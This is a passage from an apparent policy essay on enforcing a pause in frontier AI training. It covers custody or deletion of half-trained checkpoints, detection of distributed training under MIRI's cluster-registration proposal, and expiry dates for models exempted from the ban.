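Custody suits a developer that hopes for a licence later. It could encrypt the checkpoint, deposit it, and split the key with the authority so that neither could open the file alone. Governments could require this deposit on the first day of the ban and refuse to license any later run that resumed from an unregistered checkpoint. That would give honest developers a good reason to comply, though a dishonest one could deposit one copy and keep another.

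To resume a transferred run properly, the joint project would need the parameters, the optimiser state (the running averages that the training program uses to set the size of each adjustment), the code, the remaining data in its planned order, and probably some of the engineers. The price of the transfer should not depend on progress made after the announcement, because that would reward the developer for hurrying. In the example, the developer had spent almost nothing on the run itself by the announcement. But if its budget resembled OpenAI's in 2024, it would have spent $1 billion to $2 billion on experiments and other research before a run costing $105 million to $210 million. The developer would surely ask to recover some of that spending, but its claim to all of it would be weak, since it keeps what it learned and can use it in smaller models.

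Deletion would remove the model from the developer's registered machines, making theft and casual use less likely, but as Barnett objects, nobody can prove that every copy is gone. The authority would therefore have to watch for anyone resuming the run. Finishing the remaining 38 per cent within a year would take about 3,100 chips at the example's utilisation, compared with 8,000 to train the model from the start. In theory, someone could spread those 3,100 chips over about 200 clusters of 16, each small enough to avoid registration under the MIRI draft.

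In practice it would take many more chips, because training over ordinary internet connections wastes much of their capacity. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulated such networks and concluded that the original draft had left a gap. MIRI now proposes to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing power is below the limit. The change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model and require five times as many sites. MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, and thinks technicians, chip records or surprise inspections would very likely expose it. Someone who already had a checkpoint would need fewer sites and less time, so discovery would be a little less likely.

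### A frozen checkpoint and a finished model

A frozen checkpoint is less dangerous than the finished model mainly because nobody is running it. A thief who stole the finished model could use it immediately on a few chips. The example's checkpoint would already work to some extent, but the thief would need 27 million more chip-hours, followed by post-training, to get the intended model.

The difference in ability may be smaller than 38 per cent of the compute suggests. On Epoch AI's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, that much compute equals about five months of progress. Post-training can also add a great deal of ability to the same base model. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the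 better pre-training loss. These scores come from tests with varying settings, so small gaps mean little. They still suggest that a government should not treat a checkpoint as harmless just because it has yet to go through reinforcement learning. Such a checkpoint may also lack the training that teaches a finished model to refuse dangerous requests.

The checkpoint becomes easier to finish as methods improve. If a year's algorithmic progress applied fully to a half-trained model, the remaining 56 days of work on 20,000 chips would shrink to 19 days. A ban that also slowed research would reduce this effect. Even without this progress, the checkpoint would give its owner a three-month head start when the ban ended.

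The safety gained by freezing a run therefore depends on control of the chips. A frozen checkpoint has little immediate use if inspectors can see every large cluster. Otherwise, stopping the run at 62 per cent may delay the finished model by only a couple of months, and the public would lose the outside tests that the developer might have allowed if it had completed the model openly.

### Expiry dates for exempt models

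If the government allows the run to finish, it can still limit how long the developer may use the model, counting either from the day training ends or from the day the ban takes effect. A year counted from the end of training gives the developer twelve months of use even if it prolongs the run. A year counted from the ban would leave the example's model about ten months, and each extra week of training would leave one less week to sell it. Counting from the end of training is fairer to a developer with an honest delay, but counting from the ban sets a fixed end date, which is easier to enforce and avoids disputes about when post-training ends.

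The cost-recovery method that zoning authorities apply to billboards would give a period of similar length. If the model earned $20 million a month after running costs, the developer would need five to eleven months to recover the $105 million to $210 million it spent on the run. The developer might also claim its earlier research costs, which could extend the period to several years, so the law would need to specify which costs count.

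An expiry date also creates a second deadline rush. In the last months that the model can legally be used, the developer has a strong incentive to have it write as much training data and research code as possible, for use in a smaller permitted model or in whatever the developer trains after the ban. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would show this if it accurately recorded where the output went. The authority could also forbid research use from the start and allow the developer only to serve customers. Those customers would lose the model on the expiry date, but they would have known the date when they signed up.

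An exemption's expiry date doesn't work if the developer publishes the model's parameters, so the exemption has to forbid publication. When the date arrives, the developer should have to move the model into the same custody as a frozen checkpoint. Licensed chips could enforce the date automatically, so that the model would not stay in service just because the authority failed to act.
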